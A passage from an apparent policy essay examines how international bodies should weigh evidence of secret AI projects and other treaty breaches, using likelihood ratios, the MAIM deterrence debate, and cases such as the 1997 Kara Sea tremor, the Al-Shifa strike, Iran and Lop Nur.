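The stockpile would be weak evidence even if the analysts counted every chip correctly. Suppose 90% of governments running a secret project would stockpile chips, as would 60% of those planning a cloud service. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of a secret project to about 14%.

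*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the proposed red line comes very late. Hendrycks's example of such a line is thousands of AIs doing AI research without humans. By then a rival might have little time to react, and a state could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. Anthropic struggled to judge whether its own research had doubled in pace, even with access to all its data, so a foreign intelligence service would probably find it much harder.

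Sabotage may not prevent much harm either. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games described in MIRI's critique, sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them. If an attack only delays a catastrophe, M is smaller than it looks, while an attack on an innocent project can still start a war.

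Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made a related criticism, warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia and has no obvious moment to strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the warning. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so waiting for better evidence would rarely be fatal. The acceleration Anthropic reported in November makes this assumption less safe, although progress at twice the old speed is still some way short of an overnight leap.

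Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, likewise hope to deter conflict through resilience. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough or a cyberattack has less to lose from waiting, so its M is lower.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, since states will spy on each other, misread what they see and consider sabotage with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would add agreed steps of escalation, regular talks about red lines and eventually inspections, all of which should make mistakes rarer. They also say that in most projections an automated research programme takes months or years to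 reach superintelligence, which gives rivals time to respond.

Much of this is persuasive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation, accepts that the risk of escalation rises under both a deterrence regime and a race. But that risk is a reason for talks and inspections. It doesn't justify sabotage on weak evidence, because each attack on an innocent project adds to the risk. If states really do have months, they can usually check the evidence before they act.

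Two parts of the reply also work badly when the suspicion is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where other communication fails, early sabotage signals to a state that it has crossed a line. A state that has crossed no line would learn only that somebody is attacking it. They also say that a rival confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its data centres and refuses transparency despite escalating pressure. But innocent states also harden their data centres after an attack, and Mazarr recommends that they do so in advance. If more governments follow that advice, hardening will be weaker evidence of cheating.

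### The nuclear test that was an earthquake

On 16 August 1997, seismographs picked up a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Two days later, the CIA issued an alert saying that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000) cites a *Washington Post* report that the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint.

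Part of the cause was that, by coincidence, Russia had conducted a weapons experiment on 14 August. By its account, the experiment involved no nuclear chain reaction, and the treaty allowed such experiments. Preparations for them look much like preparations for a real test. The satellite and seismic evidence therefore seemed to support each other, but the satellite evidence had an innocent explanation. At first, American analysts also located the tremor using only two stations, and Sykes says somebody then entered the position of an old nuclear test as its location.

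Better information was available almost at once. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) reports that an international data centre automatically located the event about an hour after it happened, close to where experts later placed it. On 21 August, the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal faxed the Pentagon evidence that the tremor came from far offshore. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) notes that the Pentagon had had this fax for a week when the *Washington Times* reported, on 28 August, that officials suspected a test.

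The government took much longer to back down. In November the CIA announced that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but it still wouldn't say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) points out that the government had by then spent more than two months ruling out a nuclear test.

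Robert Bell, a White House official, insisted in October that the United States had never accused Russia of anything. He said officials had gone to Moscow quickly because the seismic data were already on the internet and they expected a leak, and that they had asked only for help in explaining the event. That is a reasonable defence of asking questions early, but once the matter became public, people treated the questions as an accusation. RFE/RL reported that Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, and a Congressional Research Service chronology records that the administration "formally dropped its claim" in November.

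The 1997 false alarm may have added to general distrust, but nothing in this record shows that it changed the Senate's vote on the treaty. Sykes warned that year that the Senate would probably reject the treaty if officials kept calling the event ambiguous, and in October 1999 the Senate did reject it, by 51 votes to 48. Verification was a central issue in that debate, but Sykes's later account gives more weight to a newspaper report, ten days before the vote, that the CIA couldn't monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough. That report cited two suspicious events from September 1999. Opponents had also been preparing in secret for months, many supposedly undecided senators had already made up their minds, and the vote was largely along party lines.

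Russia did not abandon the treaty either, and its parliament voted for it in 2000. A senior Russian scientist told Sykes that the same accusation at the height of the Cold War would have seriously raised tensions, so this false alarm did little harm partly because of when it happened.

The damage to credibility is easier to see. American defence officials had called four of the five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 suspicious or ambiguous, and Sykes feared that the United States would raise so many false alarms that it would not be believed about a real test. Five cases are very few, but taken literally they imply a false-alarm rate of 80%. At that rate, even if the officials flagged every real test, their suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. From a base rate of 2%, it would raise the probability of a test to 2.5%, whereas a flag from the data-centre monitor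 raises the probability of a breach to 27%. An ally who knew this record could reasonably ignore the next warning, even if it was true. This loss of credibility is part of F, and it grows with the stakes because the ignored warning may concern the worst breach.

### When waiting gives up the only chance

In 1997 the United States lost almost nothing by waiting for better data. If the tremor had been a nuclear test, the test was already over, and Sykes calculated that its yield would have been only about 50 tons of TNT, too little to be of much military use. Waiting could do more harm if the suspected breach is a forbidden AI project. Forgiveness works in repeated games because a victim of cheating can respond in the next round, but in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a breakout late in the period is final and leaves no later round in which to punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a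 state that must decide whether to start a preventive conflict before its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear caution might not carry over to AI. In its simple model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability π and otherwise brings damage D. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, striking is worthwhile only if success is worth more than (1 − π)D/π. With an 80% chance of success, that is a quarter of D. If the damage were ten times greater, success would have to be worth ten times as much to justify a strike. Waiting is safe because each side can retaliate. In the race to artificial general intelligence, according to the paper, the loser can't retaliate, so waiting doesn't make anybody safer.

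This is a strong reason to act early if the winner would dominate in every field, as the paper assumes. But the paper describes a decision to race. A state that instead bombs a nuclear-armed rival's data centres on suspicion can still expect retaliation, unless the rival's weapons have already stopped working, so the calculation must include D again.

The two dangers can be compared directly. Suppose the body could run a second, independent test on the flagged site before deciding, with the same error rates as the first, and make a finding only if that test is positive too. This would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, or one in 400, and the detection probability from 90% to 81%. It also takes time, and a real breach might do irreversible harm before the result arrives. With M at 1,000:

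| False finding (F) | Expected cost of declaring now | Expected cost of retesting if there is no hurry | Declare now if the chance of irreversible harm before the retest is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 27 | 0% |
| 100 | 73 | 31 | 18% |
| 300 | 219 | 38 | 75% |
| 500 | 366 | 45 | Never |

When F is 1, the body should declare at once, since even the small chance that a retest misses a real breach outweighs the harm of a false finding. When F is 100, the possibility that this is the only chance can still justify declaring now, but only if somebody shows that the danger is close. When F is 500, declaring now is never the best choice at 27%, however little time remains.

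MIRI proposes to address the shortage of time by drawing the red line earlier, for example at the concentration of chips such a project would need. Inspectors could then retest long before a dangerous system existed, although MIRI accepts that an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

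## Whether lowered thresholds become pretexts

In the calculations so far, accusers believe what they allege. But a government might allege a breach as a pretext for crippling a competitor's AI companies or leaving an agreement that has become inconvenient. Such pretexts may become easier to find if states accept weaker evidence that the most dangerous red lines have been crossed.

### The one-percent doctrine

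The journalist Ron Suskind described a famous example of a very low threshold in a 2006 book, and he reads the key scene aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, the CIA director told Vice President Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the 11 September attacks. Cheney answered that if there was even a 1% chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond.

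A threshold of 1% means that F/(F + M) is 0.01, so M is 99 times F. Anyone who acts on a 1% chance therefore treats a missed threat as at least 99 times as bad as a mistaken response.

That ratio is easy to defend when the response is to question two scientists, but much harder to defend when the response is a war. Suppose a terrorist attack would kill 500,000 people and a war would certainly prevent it. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the war passes the test only if a mistaken war would do less harm than about 5,050 deaths. If the war had only an even chance of preventing the attack, the limit would be about 2,525.

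Taken literally, Cheney's words go further than a 1% threshold. Someone who is certain of a threat gives no weight to the harm of being wrong, so F drops out of the calculation, and invading a country is as easy to justify as questioning a scientist. Suskind writes that the doctrine separated analysis from action. Varying the response also separates them, but how far to go still depends on the probability, and a 27% chance justified an inspection and a pause but not sanctions.

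*The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Washington Monthly's review of the book of the same name, points out that the Bush administration didn't treat every 1% threat as a certainty, and no government could. Suppose 40 governments and armed groups each pose a 1% threat, and a state has the means to attack two of them. The doctrine permits an attack on any of the 40, so the state has to choose its two targets on other grounds, which may include oil, votes or an old grudge.

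### Precaution against terrorism

Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate* reports that soon after the book appeared, Sunstein noticed that Cheney seemed to be endorsing the precautionary principle that environmentalists use. Sunstein's objection to strong versions of that principle applies here too. Attacking a country on slight evidence surely carries at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and an official who treats that chance as a certainty as well can neither attack nor hold back. A critique published by the Cato Institute notes that Sunstein also wants officials to consider who bears the burdens of a precaution. Most of the harm from a mistaken strike falls on foreigners, who can't vote the accuser out of office.

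*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) makes the comparison with environmental policy in detail. The 2002 US National Security Strategy stated that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and that this strengthened the case for acting early despite uncertainty. This is close to the expected-cost argument but includes no estimate of F. Stern and Wiener reply that policies designed to miss fewer threats generally produce more false alarms. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which searchers found none of the weapons that were the stated reason for invading.

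They also criticise the strategy for shifting the burden of proof, so that a suspected state had to show it had no forbidden weapons, which is hard because it means proving a negative. A state that admits to a few weapons seems likely to be hiding more, one that denies having any seems to be stonewalling, and inspectors who find nothing reassure nobody. But if guilty and innocent states would give the same answer equally often, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't raise the probability of a breach.

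Some exaggeration is sincere. Stern and Wiener cite a retired Israeli general, Shlomo Brom, who observed that intelligence analysts protect themselves by giving bleak warnings. If the warning proves right, they are heroes, and if it proves wrong, everyone is too relieved to complain. An analyst who has recently missed a real threat has even more reason to do this. The accuser believes the resulting accusation, so it isn't a pretext, but it still rests on probabilities that are too high.

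Defenders of preventive action have several answers. Kenneth Pollack argued before the Iraq war that the choice was between significant losses now and possibly "unimaginable" ones later. Peter Feaver listed cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. The law professor John Yoo proposed that self-defence should depend on a cost–benefit test that considers how likely an attack is, what its consequences would be and how well a preventive strike would work. Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter argued for a collective duty to stop the most dangerous governments from acquiring such weapons.

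Pollack and Feaver give good reasons to think that M is large and that missed breaches happen. Yoo's test is also stricter than Cheney's, because a war can fail it. Stern and Wiener partly agree. They accept that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons could in principle have justified acting beforehand if the likely costs had been small. They want experts in a White House office to review the full costs and risks before the government acts, as the office already does for environmental rules.

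They disagree with Yoo largely over who estimates the size and likelihood of the harm. As the Cato critique concedes, cost–benefit analysis relies on this information, but nobody has it. A government that wants a war for other reasons can therefore use whatever estimates would justify one.

### What an accusation is worth when some accusers are dishonest

Suppose an honest accuser is as reliable as the data-centre monitor, accusing in 90% of breaches and in 5% of cases where the other party complied. Its accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability of a breach from 2% to 27%.

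Suppose that one accuser in five wants a pretext and will make an accusation regardless of the evidence. Other governments can't tell these accusers from the rest.

- If there was a breach, the chance of an accusation is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1, or 92%.
- If there was no breach, the chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1, or 24%.

The likelihood ratio is 92/24, or about 3.8, and the probability of a breach rises only from 2% to about 7%.

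| Share of accusers who accuse regardless | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | Probability of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 18 | 27% |
| 1% | 15 | 24% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 16% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 4% |

Better monitoring hardly helps. Even if honest accusers never made a mistake in either direction, one dishonest accuser in five would limit the ratio to 100/20, or 5, and the probability to about 9%. A body with a threshold of 25% couldn't make a finding on an accusation alone if more than about 6% of accusers were dishonest, even if the rest were infallible.

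This also harms honest governments. When one really has seen a forbidden training run, others will give its claim only a 7% chance of being true, and more real breaches will go without a finding.

The calculation assumes that other governments have only the accuser's word. If the accuser shares its evidence, and the evidence comes from an instrument that both sides have tested, those governments can judge it directly and the accuser's motive matters much less. An accusation against an ally is also more believable, because few governments look for excuses to punish their allies. But most accusations of secret AI work would be against rivals and would rest partly on secret intelligence, so other governments would discount them the most.

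### Why a lower threshold makes pretexts cheaper

A state that wants to act against a compliant rival can keep checking until it finds something suspicious. In the earlier deterrence example, the false-alarm rate was 5% under the strict threshold and 40% under the lax one. After five independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% under the strict threshold and 92% under the lax one, so a state using the lax threshold will rarely need to invent evidence.

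If the threshold is below the base rate of breaches, the accuser doesn't need to investigate, because the rule permits action against every operator. The accuser could pick the one it most wanted to shut down.

A low threshold also makes dishonesty harder to detect afterwards. Suppose a state makes three accusations and all are false. If the cases were independent, an honest accuser that spoke only when it was at least 95% sure would be wrong all three times at most about once in 8,000. An honest accuser that spoke when it was 27% sure would be wrong all three times 39% of the time, and one that accused at random, 94% of the time. Three false accusations are therefore strong evidence of bad faith under the strict standard but only weak evidence under the lax one, because the accuser can say that it never claimed to be sure.

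If the threshold also falls as the stakes rise, the accuser can meet it by describing the suspected system as more dangerous, as in the Pascal's mugging example, without learning anything new about what the accused did.

To tell pretext from honest error in a real case, we need to know whether the accuser believed the allegation and whether the accuser would have acted without it. Whether the allegation was true is a separate question, since an accuser can use a true allegation as a pretext or sincerely believe a false one.

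### The factory in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. American officials said the factory had links to bin Laden and was producing an ingredient for the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory. The CIA reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX.

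Sudan denied the charge, let journalists visit the ruins and asked for a UN investigation, which the United States opposed. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that President Clinton and his senior advisers still stood by their judgement, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. The factory's innocence hasn't been proved, but one soil sample was very little evidence.

Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told the commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the factory and somebody then used nerve gas in the New York subway. This version of the expected-cost argument includes the harm from a missed threat but omits the harm from a mistaken strike, which was substantial because the factory made a large share of Sudan's medicines.

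Many people suspected a pretext at the time. Clinton had testified to a grand jury about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky three days before the strike, and critics said he wanted to distract the public. The commission found no reason to doubt his aides' statements that they had advised him only on grounds of national security. The embassy bombings also gave him a strong independent reason to attack al-Qaeda that week, and he struck its camps in Afghanistan on the same day. If he had only wanted a distraction, striking the camps would have been enough, without also hitting a factory that he might later have to prove was a legitimate target.

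The decision to strike was therefore more likely an honest one based on weak evidence. But the suspicion of a pretext still did harm. The commission thought that this suspicion, the doubtful evidence and the failure of the strikes had probably combined to affect later decisions about using force against bin Laden. If so, acting on weak evidence in 1998 helped weaken the later response to a real threat.

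### The finding against Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June.

The finding was narrower than its timing suggests. The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), based non-compliance on Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to co-operate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The agency had linked three of these sites to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board also found that inspectors couldn't verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran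 was building a bomb, and it supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

The Board had also called on Iran to co-operate in five resolutions since 2020 before it made the finding. Iran rejected the finding as political and, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025), immediately responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Whether or not Iran's objection is fair, the finding was about a refusal to co-operate, which is much easier to establish than a secret weapons programme.

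Israel gave a different reason for attacking. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* quotes Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as saying that Iran "could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time" if nobody stopped it. That was a prediction about what Iran could do, and the Board had made no such finding. *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that within a week Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

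Iran's foreign ministry said Israel had used the resolution as a pretext, according to The Jerusalem Post. Grossi answered that military action is a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Iran wanted to discredit the agency and Grossi wanted to protect it, so both had an interest in what they said.

The sequence of events doesn't settle the matter. Rumours of an Israeli attack were circulating before the Board voted, and an air campaign of that size takes time to plan, so the finding almost certainly didn't cause the decision to attack. It may still have influenced the date or made the attack easier to justify. Israel may also have sincerely believed that Iran was close to a weapon. In that case, it was acting on a low threshold of its own, and the Board's finding made the attack somewhat easier to justify but wasn't the reason for it.

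The attack also made the original question harder to answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) says that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes, and that the agency could no longer verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. When the Board passed a resolution in September 2026 reporting Iran to the Security Council, an Iranian minister complained that Iran's enemies had disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution. Attacking a suspected AI data centre could have the same effect. Inspectors might never learn what its chips had been used for, and an innocent operator would have no reason to let them back in.

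### The tremor at Lop Nur

In the third case, the accuser was considering doing what it accused another country of doing. On 30 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, after observing a voluntary moratorium since 1992. On 6 February 2026, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In the text of the speech, the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), the accusation comes immediately after a passage about what Trump meant by "an equal basis".

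In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) reports that China called the charge groundless and a "fabrication of pretexts" for American testing.

The CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, stated on the day of the speech that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and the CTBTO said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from its data alone.

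China's diplomats cited the first statement| in their defence, but it does little to clear China.

DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study, which estimated that decoupling makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller in rock like that at Lop Nur, China's old test site. A muffled test of 300 tons would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The network would probably have identified nothing whether or not China tested, so its failure to identify a test has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

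The other public evidence is also inconclusive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region that was consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that date but didn't rule out a covert one. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted in mid-February that no other government had confirmed the charge, but that the charge was consistent with earlier speculation by independent experts.

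There are real grounds for suspecting a pretext. The United States made the accusation more than five years after the event and three months after Trump's announcement. The energy secretary had said that the American tests would not include nuclear explosions. But by August 2026, another State Department official was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

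There is also some evidence that the officials believe their own claim. The State Department had recorded concerns about Chinese testing in 2019, long before Trump's announcement. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that in September the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled tests. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the United States was also pressing China for such visits. A government that had made the story up would have less reason to do either, though visits now might reveal little about a tiny explosion in 2020.

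The accusation could be sincere, and even true, and still be a pretext if the United States would have prepared to test anyway. Outsiders can't see the intelligence, so, like the governments in the model, they have to give the accusation less weight because the accuser may have an ulterior motive. Under an AI pause, a government that wanted to resume training could likewise accuse its rival of having secretly resumed already. If the alleged run were small enough, the accusation would be as hard to disprove as one about a muffled nuclear test.

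### Would a high threshold have stopped anyone?

A high threshold would have had the best chance of changing the outcome in Khartoum. Clinton's advisers seem to have been trying to make the right decision, and a rule requiring them to be at least 67% sure before destroying a civilian factory would probably have led them to spare it and strike only the camps. But they would have had to apply the rule to themselves, which may have been difficult in the same week as 200 funerals.

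The IAEA Board was already careful about what it declared in Iran's case, and Israel bombed the country anyway. Israel would probably still have attacked if the Board had voted the other way. The Board's caution had some value, because Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, could contradict claims about an Iranian bomb without retracting anything the Board had found. That gave other governments a reason to doubt the case for war, though it didn't protect the nuclear sites.

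The American charge against China never went before a body that could apply a threshold. The test-ban treaty provides for inspections that might have helped, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. In 2019, also under Trump, the State Department said that China had probably carried out weapon-related tests or experiments, but it did not declare a violation. By 2026 it was willing to declare one. It may have obtained better evidence or accepted a lower threshold, and outsiders can't tell which.

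A threshold matters more when the accuser needs a finding to win support for acting. Suppose ten governments each want a pretext for acting against a compliant rival. Four would act without a finding, and six need one to persuade their allies or their own parliaments. If each rival is checked once, the lax threshold leads to an average of 6.4 unjustified actions, because the four act anyway and 40% of the six get their finding. The strict threshold leads to 4.3, because it stops nearly all of the six but has no effect on the other four.

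For AI, the effect of a strict threshold for findings therefore depends largely on what the accuser wants to do. An embargo on advanced chips works only if the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines join in, and they can insist on strong evidence first. A state can sabotage a rival's data centre without anyone's agreement, so a strict threshold would do little to prevent that.

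## Whether procedures can stop bad-faith accusations

A treaty body can apply a threshold only after somebody brings it a case, and most arms control treaties leave that to the member states. A state may request an inspection to harass a rival or look around its secret sites, so drafters have given other states some power to stop a request. If that power is too weak, governments looking for a pretext can misuse the treaty, but if it is too strong, a violator's allies can block a justified inspection.

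### Who can stop a request

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and its Executive Council of 41 governments. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. That takes 31 votes, so 11 members can prevent the Council from blocking a request, as Greengarden (2020) notes in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

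The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. Under the treaty text (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996), an on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours. The Council has 51 members, so 22 can stop an inspection by voting no or abstaining. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which gives the American reading of the treaty, explains that this was a compromise. "Red-light" states wanted every inspection to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. "Green-light" states wanted the Council to approve each inspection first, and some of them wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes.

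The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under Article VI, a state can complain to the UN Security Council, where an investigation needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The IAEA can request a special inspection without anyone having made an accusation. It can do so when the information a state provides and routine inspections aren't enough for the agency to do its job. The agency has to consult the state about access, but if the state refuses, the agency's Board can call on the state to comply without delay.

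| Power | Who starts it | What stops it | Penalty for abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | 31 of 41 votes against | The accuser may have to pay some of the costs |
| Nuclear test-ban inspection | Any member state | Fewer than 30 of 51 votes in favour | Costs, and loss of certain treaty rights |
| Biological weapons complaint | Any member state | Fewer than nine of 15 votes in favour, or one veto | None in Article VI |
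| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The state refuses and the Board doesn't insist | None, as there is no accuser |

### What the default does to the two errors

The default matters most when governments would rather not take sides. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States and Ukraine were running a military biological programme. The request failed, with two members voting for it, three against and ten abstaining. If the 41 governments on the chemical weapons Council had split in the same proportions over an inspection, it would have gone ahead, because only about eight would have voted to block it, far short of the 31 needed. Some of the abstainers would presumably have voted differently if abstaining had allowed the inspection.

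A red-light rule therefore accepts some pointless inspections in order to miss fewer breaches. Its weakness is that an accuser with enough loyal allies on the Council can force an inspection of anyone, even on weak evidence. Under a green-light rule, an accused state with 22 allies and bystanders can block an inspection even when the evidence is strong. Under either rule, the vote may depend more on alliances than on whether there was a breach.

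The better default depends on how much an inspection harms an innocent party. In the response ladder described earlier, an inspection did 1 unit of harm to an innocent operator and brought 50 units of benefit if there was a breach, so a 2% chance of a breach was enough to justify it. A red-light rule suits that case. If the inspection exposed military secrets and so did 50 units of harm, the threshold would be 50%, and it would make sense to require a vote in favour. Test-ban inspections can be burdensome because they can last 60 days, can be extended by up to 70 more, and may involve drilling.

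The test-ban treaty also changes its default once an inspection is under way. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. An AI treaty could do the reverse, letting inspectors in quickly for a limited visit but requiring a vote before they read an operator's code.

Waiting for a vote can improve the decision. In the Kara Sea case of 1997, the CIA issued its alert on 18 August. If the treaty had been in force and the United States had requested an inspection that day, the Council would have had until 22 August to vote. Before the vote, the treaty's director-general would have had to give the Council the monitoring network's data and anything a member state sent in. The Norwegian evidence that the tremor came from far offshore was ready on 21 August, a day before the deadline.

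But waiting also gives a guilty party time to hide evidence. Under the test-ban treaty, the accused state learns of an inspection request within six hours, while the inspectors may take six days to arrive. That delay is tolerable for an underground nuclear explosion, which leaves radioactive traces, though some of them fade quickly. It would be much worse for a training run, because an operator could delete the logs in an afternoon. An AI treaty with a green-light rule would need to freeze the records as soon as a request arrived and hold the vote afterwards.

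### Penalties for abusive requests

After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If it finds abuse, it considers whether the accuser should bear some of the inspection's cost, which is a small risk for a rich government.

The test-ban treaty is stricter. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can charge the accuser for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, the Council can impose these penalties without asking the full conference of member states.

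Neither treaty penalises a state merely for being wrong, which is sensible. When the chance of a breach is 27%, an honest accuser will be wrong nearly three times out of four, and the inspection is still worth making. But the Council then has to judge the accuser's motives, which outsiders could not do with any confidence in the Lop Nur case.

The penalties also apply only to requests, so a government that makes its accusation at a press conference risks none of them. Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, reports that Moscow regularly accuses Kyiv of using toxic chemicals and breaking the convention. Repeating a charge in public is less risky than submitting it to a procedure that could show it to be false.

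### Powers that states hardly use

As far as is publicly known, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in the convention's first 20 years. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging governments to set a precedent for challenge inspections.

Nobody has used the test-ban treaty's inspections either, because the treaty isn't in force. Russia's complaint in 2022 was the first under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. The two well-known cases of IAEA special inspections date from the early 1990s. Romania invited one in 1992 to examine its former dictatorship's nuclear work. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and the next month announced it was leaving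 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A shortage of suspected breaches doesn't explain why challenge inspections have gone unused. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government, which joined the convention in 2013. Several other things discourage a state from asking:

- The accused may demand an inspection in return. Greengarden suggests that several states should make the request together, so that no one of them is an obvious target.
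- The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may expose its spies or satellites. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding thousands of tons of chemical agent but never requested an inspection. The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker thought it might not have wanted to reveal its intelligence.
- If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to have been proved innocent. The accused has some chance to arrange this, because it can dispute the boundary of the site. If talks fail 72 hours after the inspectors reach the boundary it proposed, that boundary becomes final.
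- Governments disagree about what must come first. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before asking. The European Union replies that the convention only encourages consultation, since the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible".

Tucker also warned that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more politically charged it will become and the greater the burden of proof on whoever finally uses it. If so, the threshold for requesting an inspection has been rising for decades, even though no one voted to raise it.

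The chemical weapons allegations against Sudan are the current test. In September 2026 *The Washington Post* published documents that it said pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that former OPCW officials found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals but couldn't conclude that chemical weapons were the cause. Sudan denies using such weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that Sudan said in July it was ready to co-operate with the OPCW in checking the American allegations.

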